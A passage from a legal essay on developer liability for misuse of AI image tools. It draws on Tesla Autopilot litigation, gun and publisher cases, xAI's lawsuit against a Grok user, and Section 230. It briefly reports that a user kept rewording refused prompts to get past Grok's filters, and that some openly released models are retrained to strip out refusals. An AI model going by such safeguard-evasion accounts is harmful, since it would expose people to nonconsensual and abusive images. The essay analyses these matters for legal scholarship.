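Tesla had told the public two different things about Autopilot. It wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the lane-keeping feature, was only for highways and "a fully attentive driver". But it also released a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during production. In a 2017 TED talk, Musk predicted that Tesla owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them in about two years.

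There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard anything Musk had said about the car. He testified that his ideas about Autopilot came from information on the car itself, and that he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

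The victims claimed that Tesla had designed and manufactured the car badly, failed to warn drivers, and carelessly made false statements (negligent misrepresentation). In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims (Fortune, 2025) but let the design and warning claims proceed (Claims Journal, 2025). The claim that Tesla's statements were themselves wrongful therefore failed before trial, but the jury still heard some of those statements as evidence about the car.

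On August 1, 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette University Law School (2025) reported. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

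*Benavides* supports the idea that a maker should plan for the beliefs its advertising creates, even when the manual contradicts them. But it is an imperfect precedent for an uncensored mode, because Tesla allegedly made drivers feel safer than they were, and McGee was careless. The student in the fake-nude example was not mistaken about anything and acted deliberately. At most, the developer's marketing made him think that nobody would mind, or that the tool's owners were on his side.

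One piece of that marketing, the No Limits button, is easier to connect to the student than Musk's talk was to McGee, because the student had to press it to use the mode and so must have seen it. The terms of use forbade unlawful images, but a jury might reasonably think that he paid more attention to the button. This doesn't prove the label changed his behaviour, although experiments with feature names suggest that labels can.

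Marketing can also suggest that a company left out a safeguard to help sell the product. In *Benavides*, the victims said that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars stop unnecessarily and perhaps cause crashes.

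The image tool's developer would find it harder to make the first of those arguments, because its slogan implies that rivals already have working filters. The slogan also suggests that the developer knew it was leaving one out, but doesn't prove why. Perhaps the filter was expensive or blocked too many lawful pictures, and the marketing team then presented its absence as a benefit. To prove that the developer left it out to attract customers, the classmate would need emails, meeting notes or testimony.

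She would also need an answer to *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985). A stray shot in a Louisiana bar had paralysed Joseph Perkins, and a kidnapper had killed Kathy Newman, a medical student. The plaintiffs argued that the guns were defective because they were small enough to hide and the makers sold them to the general public. The Fifth Circuit called small size "a central attribute of the design". Because it found nothing wrong with the guns, it would not let a jury weigh their risks against their benefits. A developer could likewise argue that an uncensored mode is not defective, since the customer wanted a tool without filters and received one. Its marketing would even help this defence by showing that people paid for the lack of filters.

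This is a serious objection, but *Perkins* applied Louisiana law as it stood before the 1998 Restatement, which requires a safer alternative but not a malfunction. A gun that nobody can conceal is a different kind of gun, whereas an image tool that blocks requests to undress real people can still draw everything else its rivals block. The classmate's answer is stronger if she proposes a narrow filter. If she proposes all the filters that ordinary image generators use, she is asking the developer to sell a different product.

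### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows where marketing fits into the design test. Suppose customers will upload one million photographs of real people, and each misused photograph costs a different victim $20,000. A safeguard would cost $5 million and stop 80% of the misuse.

| Share of photographs misused | Victims | Total loss | Loss the safeguard prevents | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
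| 0.1% | 1,000 | $20 million | $16 million | $5 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | $2 million | $1.6 million | $5 million |

The safeguard is well worth its cost at the higher rate but not at the lower one. Lawyers often write this comparison as *B* < *PL*, a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Here, *PL* is the loss that the safeguard would prevent, and *B* should also include the cost to users of any lawful pictures it blocks by mistake. At a misuse rate of 0.1%, the safeguard prevents $11 million more in losses than it costs, so it is still worthwhile unless those mistakes cost users more than $11 for each photograph uploaded.

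The break-even misuse rate is about 0.031%, or one photograph in 3,200. The dispute is over whether a reasonable developer would have expected more misuse than that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary customers misuse 0.01% of their photographs, and that people who come because other systems refused to make a fake nude for them misuse 5%. The overall rate passes break-even once the second group supplies about one photograph in 235. A jury could easily believe that the group would supply that many if the developer aimed its slogan at people other systems had refused. That belief would be harder to defend if the developer had advertised the tool for restoring old family portraits.

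The developer doesn't have to be sure of the higher rate, either. If it should have foreseen even a 24% chance that the rate would be 0.1% instead of 0.01%, it should have expected the safeguard to prevent slightly more than $5 million of loss on average.

The classmate's expert could not get the rate itself from a slogan and would need records of refused requests, complaints from victims, or experience with similar tools. The marketing helps the jury decide which tools count as similar. The developer's expert would compare the product to general image generators, while the classmate's expert would compare it to apps sold for undressing people. The jury could sensibly choose between these comparisons based on how the developer described the product to customers.

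### When the danger is already public

Marketing adds almost nothing to the proof that a developer could foresee a general kind of harm if everyone already knows about the danger. Baldocchi cites figures showing that 96% of online deepfakes were pornographic in 2019, and 98% in 2023. Anyone who launches an image tool today knows that some customers will try to make fake nudes, however the tool is marketed.

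Marketing can still help estimate how often customers would misuse this particular tool and show that the developer left out the filter on purpose. Other evidence is often better on both points. In the three months that McGee owned his Tesla, the car recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and kept using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use of it. These records were far more specific than a commercial McGee may never have seen. An AI developer may have similar records of customers who repeatedly ask for fake nudes.

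Companies sometimes argue in their defence that nobody needs protection from a danger the public already knows about. The Seventh Circuit reasoned partly in this way about speeding, and the Fifth Circuit did so about handguns. The argument makes some sense when the person at risk is the user, who can take care. It makes much less sense for the classmate, who can't stop someone from uploading her photograph even if she knows about fake nudes.

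If courts treat a boast about a missing filter as evidence against the developer, its lawyers will tell it to stop boasting, and it may leave the design alone. Without the boasts, the product would probably attract fewer people who want to misuse it. But its victims would have just as strong a complaint about the missing filter and less evidence to prove it.

### An edgy image and a duty to strangers

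A reputation for edginess is poor evidence that a developer could foresee a specific harm. People call a chatbot edgy because it swears, mocks politicians or tells tasteless jokes, and none of that makes fake nudes more likely. "No limits" is nearly as vague. A lawyer could use the phrase to argue that the developer should have foreseen fake nudes, bomb recipes, libel or computer viruses, so it is weak evidence that the developer could foresee any one of them. An employee's post that spicy mode "can do nudity" is much better evidence, because it describes something the product can do.

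Even specific warnings of misuse are sometimes not enough to make a company liable. In the 1980s, a man found a contract killer through a classified advertisement in the magazine *Soldier of Fortune* and hired him to murder his wife. Her family sued the magazine. They introduced news reports that linked its classified advertisements to at least five crimes, and showed that investigators had contacted its staff about two of them. The jury awarded $9.4 million, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict in *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune* (1989). The advertisement had offered ex-Marines for high-risk assignments, which might have meant lawful work such as guarding people. The court would not make publishers reject every ambiguous advertisement that might lead to harm.

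The magazine had only printed somebody else's advertisement, whereas the image tool's developer wrote its own slogan and built the product that made the picture, so the developer has less of an excuse. But *Eimann* shows the risk for plaintiffs of relying on a company's general reputation. The magazine's readers knew it as a journal for mercenaries, and it had reason to know that some advertisers were criminals, yet the court found that it had no duty to reject this advertisement.

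In some states, foreseeability does not create a duty to strangers, as New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta*. Others start from a broader rule. Under a later part of the Restatement, as Mukherjee and Chang note, anyone whose behaviour puts others at risk of physical injury must take reasonable care. Under it, conduct can also be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. That would help the classmate if the student had used the tool to plan an assault, but her injury is distress, and courts limit negligence claims for distress much more tightly than claims for physical injury.

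Product liability partly avoids the problem, because a maker's duty generally extends to bystanders such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had bought nothing from Tesla. But the Restatement defines a product mainly as "tangible personal property", and an image tool on a website is not tangible. Judges who treat software as a product have to depart from that definition or argue by analogy. Even an advertisement that clearly proves the developer expected the harm has no bearing on whether the law compensates distress or treats software as a product.

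### What the jury gets to see

The rule against hearsay, which keeps many second-hand statements out of court, does not stop plaintiffs from quoting a company's own advertisements against it. The company has a more promising objection if it can argue that the advertisements are irrelevant. Under the federal rules, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

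Tesla (2025) made both objections in a post-trial motion. It argued that Musk's statements were about what cars would do in the future, not about the 2019 Model S, and that the victims' lawyers had turned the trial into one "about Elon Musk". Both objections have some merit. McGee had bought a version of the car without the hardware that later self-driving software would need, so a prediction about sleeping drivers did not describe it. Jurors might also punish a company because they dislike its famous executive.

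Whether such statements are relevant depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. To use Musk's statements to explain why McGee looked down, the victims needed evidence that he had heard them, and they had none. They did not need that evidence to show what Tesla should have expected drivers in general to believe. This second use fits a design claim, because a carmaker designs for all its drivers. A judge can tell jurors to consider a statement for one purpose only, but nobody can be sure that they will. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that Tesla had offered no new argument that justified doing so (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026).

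Hindsight is a danger in any design case, because jurors already know that the harm happened. To limit this, Florida law directs jurors to judge a product by the knowledge available when the company made it, not when the injury occurred. Marketing such as a launch post is dated and written before anyone knows who will sue, so it is a better record of what the company was thinking than an executive's testimony years later.

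But lawyers choose the posts after the harm, and a company that publishes thousands of them will have a few that look terrible in retrospect, so jurors should ask what the rest were like. If the image tool's developer published 200 posts about fantasy art and one joke about undressing people, the joke is weak evidence of whom it built the tool for, unless the joke was the launch announcement, which would make it strong evidence. Posts from after the harm can't show what the developer foresaw. Under the federal rules of evidence, the classmate also could not use the developer's later decision to rename the button or add a filter to prove a defect, though she could use the new filter to show that one was feasible if the developer denied it.

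### Punitive damages

Compensatory damages repay what a victim lost, while punitive damages punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Marketing may matter most to punitive damages, because they depend largely on the company's state of mind. A missing filter might be an oversight, but a developer can't claim that if it advertised the filter's absence. If the developer also knew that people were suffering as a result, a jury may decide that it did not care.

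Florida sets a very high standard for punitive damages in product cases, requiring clear and convincing evidence of "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", according to a state Supreme Court decision that Tesla quotes. *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Judge Bloom let the jury in *Benavides* consider punitive damages because there was enough evidence that Tesla knew of dangers associated with Autopilot. Knowing about a danger is different from advertising in a way that makes it worse. Tesla says that the plaintiffs' argument about Musk's statements failed at trial. It also objected to evidence about those statements, other crashes and its handling of data, and says that the judge rejected much of this evidence as a basis for punitive damages. If Tesla is right, the $200 million award is weaker support for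 using marketing as evidence than it looks.

A California ruling connects the two more directly. Jovani Maldonado, who was 15, died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup truck. According to Singleton's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, Judge Rebekah Evenson held in March 2025 that a jury could decide whether Musk had fraudulently led the driver to believe that Autopilot could drive the car by itself. She also tied those statements to possible punitive damages. The ruling came before trial, so it shows only that the argument could go to a jury.

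The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side, warns companies that they risk punishment when their marketing seems to overpromise. The image tool's developer did not overpromise, so the case for punishing it would be that it knew what people did with such tools and advertised the lack of a safeguard anyway. Florida's product standard fits that case poorly because a fake nude does not usually endanger anyone's life. California's fits better because it allows punishment for conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety.

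Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive award in *Benavides*, which is nearly five times its share of the compensatory damages. It argues that Florida law limits the award to three times that share, or about $127 million, and that the US Constitution limits it to the share itself. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before trial.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of those states asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury mainly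 blamed the driver. This argument isn't convincing by itself, because a company can behave very badly and still bear less than half the blame for a crash.

Tesla has a better argument in *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on evidence that the company calls materially identical. A federal court applying Florida law would normally have to reach the same result if it can't distinguish the facts. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since. The court could cancel the punitive award and still uphold the finding that Tesla was partly responsible for the crash.

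## The view that the user alone is responsible

In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a Grok user in South Carolina who was already facing criminal charges there of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleged that he had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, including child sexual abuse material. It asked a federal court in Texas to award damages and permanently ban him from its service. According to Quartz (2026), Reuters described the suit as among the earliest by an AI company against a user over explicit content.

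xAI's complaint argues that the user is to blame. It calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports. In passages quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), the company writes that "not all users have good intentions" and that it therefore draws "a bright line on permissible usage". It alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts. Grok refused them, and he kept rewording them to get past its filters, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). Deepfake Watch (2026) quotes xAI's phrase for this, a "calculated scheme to weaponize" the tool.

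The company, now called SpaceXSI, took the same position when Virginia and Oregon sued it in November. It said that child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place in Grok, and that people who try to make such material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law" (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

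Many people would hold the user alone responsible. Hardly anyone thinks a camera maker should be liable for a voyeur's photographs, or Adobe for a fake nude made in Photoshop. The user chooses the victim, decides to do harm and usually knows that it is wrong. Punishing the user leaves the tool unchanged for everyone else, whereas a developer held liable for misuse will probably add filters that also hinder legitimate users.

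If xAI's account is right, this argument fits Harwood very well. He lied about who he was and worked around refusals, so he must have known that xAI did not want him to make those images. The argument fits the student in the fake-nude example less well, because he deceived nobody. He pressed a button that the developer had labelled "No Limits" and asked for what he wanted.

It is also odd to call Grok neutral, because unlike a camera, it refuses some requests, and xAI decides which ones. xAI's January restrictions on @Grok's edits of real people applied even to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Virginia's complaint also contradicts the claim of neutrality, alleging that Musk himself led the decision to set Grok apart through sexual content, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok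 chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

xAI's best point against Harwood is that Grok kept refusing him. But this is an argument that xAI took reasonable care, which matters only if a developer has some duty to take care in the first place. It might defeat a design claim, because a filter can be reasonable even if a determined person eventually gets past it. It does not show that the user is the only one who can be responsible.

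Holding users responsible also requires identifying them, often with the developer's help. In a lawsuit that Techdirt quotes, a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her as a child. xAI reported the matter to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but she says the company submitted only the original photograph and did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the information that would have identified the stepfather. If that is true, xAI made it harder to prosecute the kind of person it says should be prosecuted.

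### What the terms forbid

In its acceptable use policy of January 2025, xAI (2025) told customers that they could use its service "as you see fit" if they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails. The policy banned pornographic likenesses of people, sexualising children and violating anyone's privacy, but did not specifically mention undressing people. By the time xAI sued Harwood, the policy specifically mentioned it. The August 2026 version from SpaceXSI (2026) bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" or otherwise altering someone's image to show them in a sexual context. It also bans jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and no longer includes the words "as you see fit".

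The newer wording clearly covers what the student did. It is less clear whether the January 2025 wording covers many of the pictures that users made on X, since a picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also do not govern Grok on X, which comes under X's own terms. A company that relies on a ban has to show that the ban applied to the product the user used.

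These terms make users responsible for their inputs and the outputs they get. They also contain an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses from claims over their use of the service. xAI wants Harwood to pay if his alleged victims sue the company. It may have difficulty enforcing the indemnity, because Texas law governs the terms, and Texas courts generally refuse to make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. The October 2026 clause is very broad but does not mention the company's own negligence.

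An indemnity would not help a developer much against the classmate. She never agreed to the terms, so they cannot take away her claim. If she won, the developer would have to pay her and then seek reimbursement from a student who has no money.

A user may not be bound by terms he had little chance to notice. In a privacy case, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on whether updated terms bind existing users, and that a lot depends on the details of the interface. These disputes are about where people can sue, but if few customers notice a ban in the terms, it is also unlikely to discourage many of them.

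A ban deserves more weight if the company enforces it. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. If these figures are right, xAI does enforce its ban, but they also make it harder for the company to claim that it could not foresee further misuse of this kind.

Public statements can also support the developer. The Harwood complaint opens with a January 2026 post in which Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. That post is evidence in xAI's favour of how it positioned Grok. But Techdirt points out that Musk had earlier drawn attention to the bikini trend by joining in, and that he gave the warning only after news outlets reported that users were doing this to children. A jury would have to consider the earlier post as well as the warning.

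There is no general rule for whether a ban in the terms outweighs marketing that contradicts it. In *Maynard*, the Georgia court treated Snap's warning partly as a sign that the company could foresee the danger. A clear ban should usually outweigh a vague slogan if customers see the ban and the company enforces it. The ban should carry little weight if the company also advertises what it forbids, because customers will reasonably conclude that the company doesn't mean it.

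### Lawful reasons to want fewer refusals

Many people who want an uncensored mode have no plan to hurt anyone. A crime novelist needs a convincing murder, and a writer of erotica needs sex scenes. Security researchers write attack code to test systems they have permission to attack. A nurse may need to know which common drugs are deadly together. Someone who asks about immigration or abortion may want a frank argument instead of an explanation of why the subject is sensitive. AI systems sometimes refuse such requests because they cannot tell who is asking, or because their developers would rather refuse some harmless requests than help someone commit a serious crime.

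Some developers promote their models to these people. Eric Hartford, a programmer, removes refusals from training data, retrains openly available language models on it, and releases many of them under the name Dolphin. In a 2023 blog post on uncensored models, he argued that fiction needs evil characters, that one country's politics should not be built into everyone's model, and that a computer should do what its owner wants. Venice, a company founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, advertises its AI service as private and uncensored.

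Hartford tells users in Dolphin's release notes that they are responsible for what they create with the model, and advises anyone who offers it as a service to add their own safeguards first. So even a committed supporter of uncensored models sees a difference between giving a programmer a model to run at home and running a website that anyone can use, as the image tool's developer did.

Because many people want "uncensored" products for lawful reasons, the word is poor evidence that a developer wanted criminals as customers. Justice Kagan reasoned similarly about guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. This lawful demand is also a good reason for courts not to treat every missing filter as a defect, since people who lose out from excessive filtering rarely sue and juries seldom hear from them.

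But it does little to justify the omission that hurt the classmate. Most of these people want text, and none of them needs a realistic nude of a private person who hasn't consented. Political satire is a harder case. Cartoonists have long drawn rulers naked, and a filter against sexual images of real people would block an AI version of the same joke. A developer could reasonably argue for exempting public figures and obvious caricature, but that would not cover a realistic picture of a student.

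### Free speech and advertising

Developers also have a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects advertising, though less than it protects political speech. The usual test comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about advertising by an electricity company. A court asks:

1. Is the advertising misleading, or does it concern unlawful activity? If so, the First Amendment does not protect it.
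2. If not, does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly and materially advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The government has to prove its case on the last three points.

A dispute over gun advertising shows how demanding this can be. In 2022, California banned gun companies from advertising in any way that "reasonably appears to be attractive to minors", with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The publisher of *Junior Shooters*, a gun magazine for young people, stopped distributing it in the state and sued, along with several gun groups. In *Junior Sports Magazines Inc. v. Bonta*, Judge Lee (2023) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the law was probably unconstitutional.

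California argued that the advertising concerned unlawful activity, because minors cannot buy guns there. Lee replied that minors can use guns for hunting and target shooting under adult supervision, and that the state even gives young hunters a discount on licences. The law also covered advertisements to adults, who can buy guns, if those advertisements might appeal to minors.

Lee accepted that California had a substantial interest in preventing gun violence and illegal possession by minors. But the state admitted that it did not know of any minor who had unlawfully bought a gun in California. It relied on common sense and offered no evidence that truthful advertisements for lawful uses led minors to violence. Lee held that common sense is enough only when the connection is so direct and obvious that evidence would be almost unnecessary. He contrasted this with a tobacco case in which the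 Supreme Court had several studies linking advertising to underage smoking.

He also thought the law went much too far because it might have banned an advertisement aimed at adults for a camouflage-coloured gun, or one for a hunting rifle with less recoil for young shooters. The Ninth Circuit's follow-up ruling in *Junior Sports Magazines Inc. v. Bonta* (2025) extended the block to the entire statute, including a section that stopped gun companies from using minors' personal information to market guns to them.

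A state that banned developers from calling their products uncensored would have similar trouble. Most of what an uncensored mode does is lawful, and the state would need real evidence that the word leads to misuse. Developers could also object that the law favoured one side of a debate if it still allowed them to boast about their safeguards. Judge VanDyke, who agreed with Lee, wanted courts to apply their strictest test to advertising laws that suppress a viewpoint.

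The classmate is seeking damages rather than a ban, but ordering a company to pay damages for what it said can also violate the First Amendment. Her best answer is that her claim covers only promotion that encourages illegal acts. Lee stressed that California's law was not limited in this way, and Palmer allowed the *Soto* claim to proceed because the complaint alleged illegal encouragement. But the developer's slogan, "Makes what the others won't," does not mention anything illegal. Lee also cited a decision that advertising a lawful product to a mixed audience still concerns lawful activity, even if some of the audience cannot legally use the product. The developer could similarly argue that its slogan remains protected even if some readers want fake nudes.

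The deception claims against xAI face much less of a problem, because misleading advertising has no protection under the first question.

### When a seller wants criminals as customers

The First Amendment did not protect a publisher that admitted it wanted criminals as customers. In 1993, a contract killer named James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him to inherit the boy's $2 million injury settlement. Perry had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, Paladin Press's manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

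Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions. For that purpose only, it conceded that its marketing was "intended to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals", that it intended them to use the book to commit murder, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Fourth Circuit held in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (Luttig, 1997) that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and sent the case back for trial.

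*Rice* contradicts the view that only the user can be responsible. Perry planned and carried out three murders, but a jury could still have found Paladin, which published the book he used, liable for helping him. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, and its insurer then decided not to risk a jury trial, according to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*. Paladin also withdrew the book from its catalogue.

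Because of the concessions, *Rice* is a weaker guide to the liability of an ordinary seller, who would never make them. But Luttig added that a jury could have found the same intent without the concessions, because the book was presented as an instruction book on murder, promoted murder enthusiastically and had no plausible lawful use. Its marketing was further evidence. Paladin's catalogue promised that readers would learn how to "get in, do the job and get out without getting caught", followed by "For academic study only!" Luttig thought a jury could easily read the disclaimer as "transparent sarcasm" meant to attract buyers.

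An AI developer's terms of use can fail in the same way if its marketing treats them as a joke. A tongue-in-cheek disclaimer such as "for artistic purposes only, of course" next to an undressing feature would probably make the developer's position worse. xAI's bans differ from Paladin's disclaimer because the company suspends people who break them.

The rest of the comparison also favours xAI. Luttig noted that readers had to order *Hit Man* from a specialist catalogue, so its audience was largely people already interested in killing for money. Millions of people use Grok for ordinary purposes. An app advertised for undressing classmates in photos would be much closer to *Hit Man*. Luttig also warned that the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher that merely knew or could foresee that people would misuse its information. Otherwise, publishing useful information to a large audience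 would be risky. This could matter a great deal to AI developers if courts treat AI output as protected speech, which is unsettled.

*Rice* is more useful to a plaintiff who relies on marketing as evidence. Luttig quoted a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment does not prohibit "the evidentiary use of speech" to prove intent. A developer might therefore have a constitutional right to publish its slogan, but a jury in a design case could still consider it as evidence. This makes the free-speech argument a much stronger defence against a wrongful marketing claim than against a design claim that uses the same advertisement as evidence.

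### Whether lawsuits would make anyone safer

Part of the case against holding developers liable concerns the effects of liability. If marketing can be used as evidence, developers may stop boasting without changing the product. Worse, they could also become less willing to disclose information honestly. A parent, an employer or a journalist can learn something from a label that says "uncensored". A developer that publishes tests showing that its filter misses one request in twenty helps people decide whether to use the product, but also gives evidence to anyone who sues.

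Courts can reduce this problem by distinguishing between disclosing a filter's failures and inviting people to exploit them. A technical report that lists the failures only discloses them, and it may help the developer show that it took care. A launch post that presents them as a reason to subscribe is closer to an invitation. The distinction will not always be easy to draw, and a cautious lawyer may tell the developer to publish neither. But silence may not keep the failures hidden, because plaintiffs can obtain internal test results once a case gets past a motion to dismiss.

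A broader objection is that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, is a poor way to govern AI misuse. Cases take years, and juries in different states can reach different answers about the same product. A developer can learn from a verdict that its filter was inadequate, but not what an adequate one would be. A small developer might not survive the uncertainty even if it eventually won.

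Partly because of such problems, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. The government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that obtained a certificate would be protected from tort liability when customers misused its systems. Several bodies could compete, and the government would oversee them to stop them from attracting developers with lax standards.

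This would address the complaint about uncertainty, since developers would know in advance what they had to do. The obvious weakness is that certifiers compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and victims have no say in which certifier a developer chooses. Whether government oversight could prevent this would depend on how quickly officials noticed a bad certifier and whether they were willing to remove it.

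Ball's proposal also differs from the view that the user alone is responsible. Ball argues that policing harmful uses is not enough, and lists safeguards that only developers of the most advanced systems can take primary responsibility for, including resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests. Developers earn the protection by meeting a higher standard of care. A developer that sold an uncensored mode with no filter against fake nudes might struggle to get a certificate, depending on the certifier's standards.

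A certified developer could still face some claims about its marketing. Ball limits the safe harbour to tort claims because it mainly aims to prevent the gravest harms, such as physical injury and loss of property. It would not cover claims under consumer protection laws, so Virginia, Oregon and Baltimore could still bring their cases against xAI. The classmate would lose her negligence and design claims against a certified developer but could still try an unfair trade practices claim over the slogan. Her lawyers would then have the same reason to focus on the advertising as gun victims' lawyers had after 2005.

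## Whether AI developers have an immunity like the gunmakers'

No federal statute protects AI developers as the PLCAA protects gunmakers. The closest law is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. In the fake-nude example, an AI developer can use it as a defense to the classmate's lawsuit only if a court treats the picture as the student's content rather than the image tool's. One trial judge rejected a similar argument in March 2026, but no appeals court is known to have decided the issue.

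### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The magazine Reason explains that if someone defames a person on Facebook, whoever wrote the post is responsible, not Meta. A judge applies the statute only if the defendant runs an online service, the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content came from somebody else.

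The last question is the difficult one for AI. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it, so a website and its user can both be providers. In a 2008 case, the Ninth Circuit considered Roommates.com, a site that required people looking for housemates to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would live with children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect those questions or the searches based on the answers, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination. Section 230 did protect the site's open comments box, where users chose what to write.

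Section 230 has no counterpart to the predicate exception, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. The Sandy Hook families could sue despite the PLCAA by alleging that Remington had knowingly broken a marketing statute. The same allegation would not help the classmate if Section 230 covered her claim, so she has to show that it doesn't.

The statute's immunity does not extend to federal criminal law. But according to the law firm Proskauer, a judge in a case about a cryptocurrency app in Apple's store considered it settled that this exception covers only prosecutions, not civil suits based on criminal statutes. The Tennessee teenagers suing xAI under Masha's Law therefore cannot rely on the exception.

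### Whose picture it is

The student supplied the classmate's photograph and the request, but no picture of the classmate naked existed until the image tool added the nudity. Since the nudity is what makes the picture harmful, the tool seems to have contributed materially to the wrong. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, similarly argues that when a chatbot produces a defamatory false statement that did not exist in any form before, the AI company is its creator.

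The developer would reply that the tool is neutral and only did what the student asked. The law firm Crowell argues that Section 230 covers generative AI, partly because the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm in *Taamneh* as a passive channel for other people's posts. But *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism, and the Court decided it without interpreting Section 230. Twitter's algorithm also selected from posts people had already written, whereas an image generator creates something new.

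The neutral-tool argument is stronger for some AI output than for the fake nude. According to an article in Lawfare, the argument is plausible when Grok repeats a user's question on X or points to existing reports, but weaker when it writes its own answer. The article compares this to *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit refused to apply Section 230 to a company's own processing of public records. By that reasoning, a developer might be protected when its chatbot quotes a newspaper, but not when the chatbot summarizes the newspaper falsely.

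Marketing might also affect whether a court considers a tool neutral. The classmate would argue that a developer that labels a button "No Limits" is inviting unlawful pictures. The Sixth Circuit's 2014 decision in *Jones v. Dirty World* suggests that this argument is weak by itself. Users of a gossip site called TheDirty.com posted sexual allegations about Sarah Jones, and a jury awarded her $338,000. The appeals court overturned the award because encouraging users to post gossip did not make the site a developer of what they wrote. It added that the site's name did not suggest it would publish only unlawful material, and a judge could say the same of "No Limits". The classmate's stronger argument is that her case differs because TheDirty.com's users wrote the posts themselves.

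### The first rulings on generative AI

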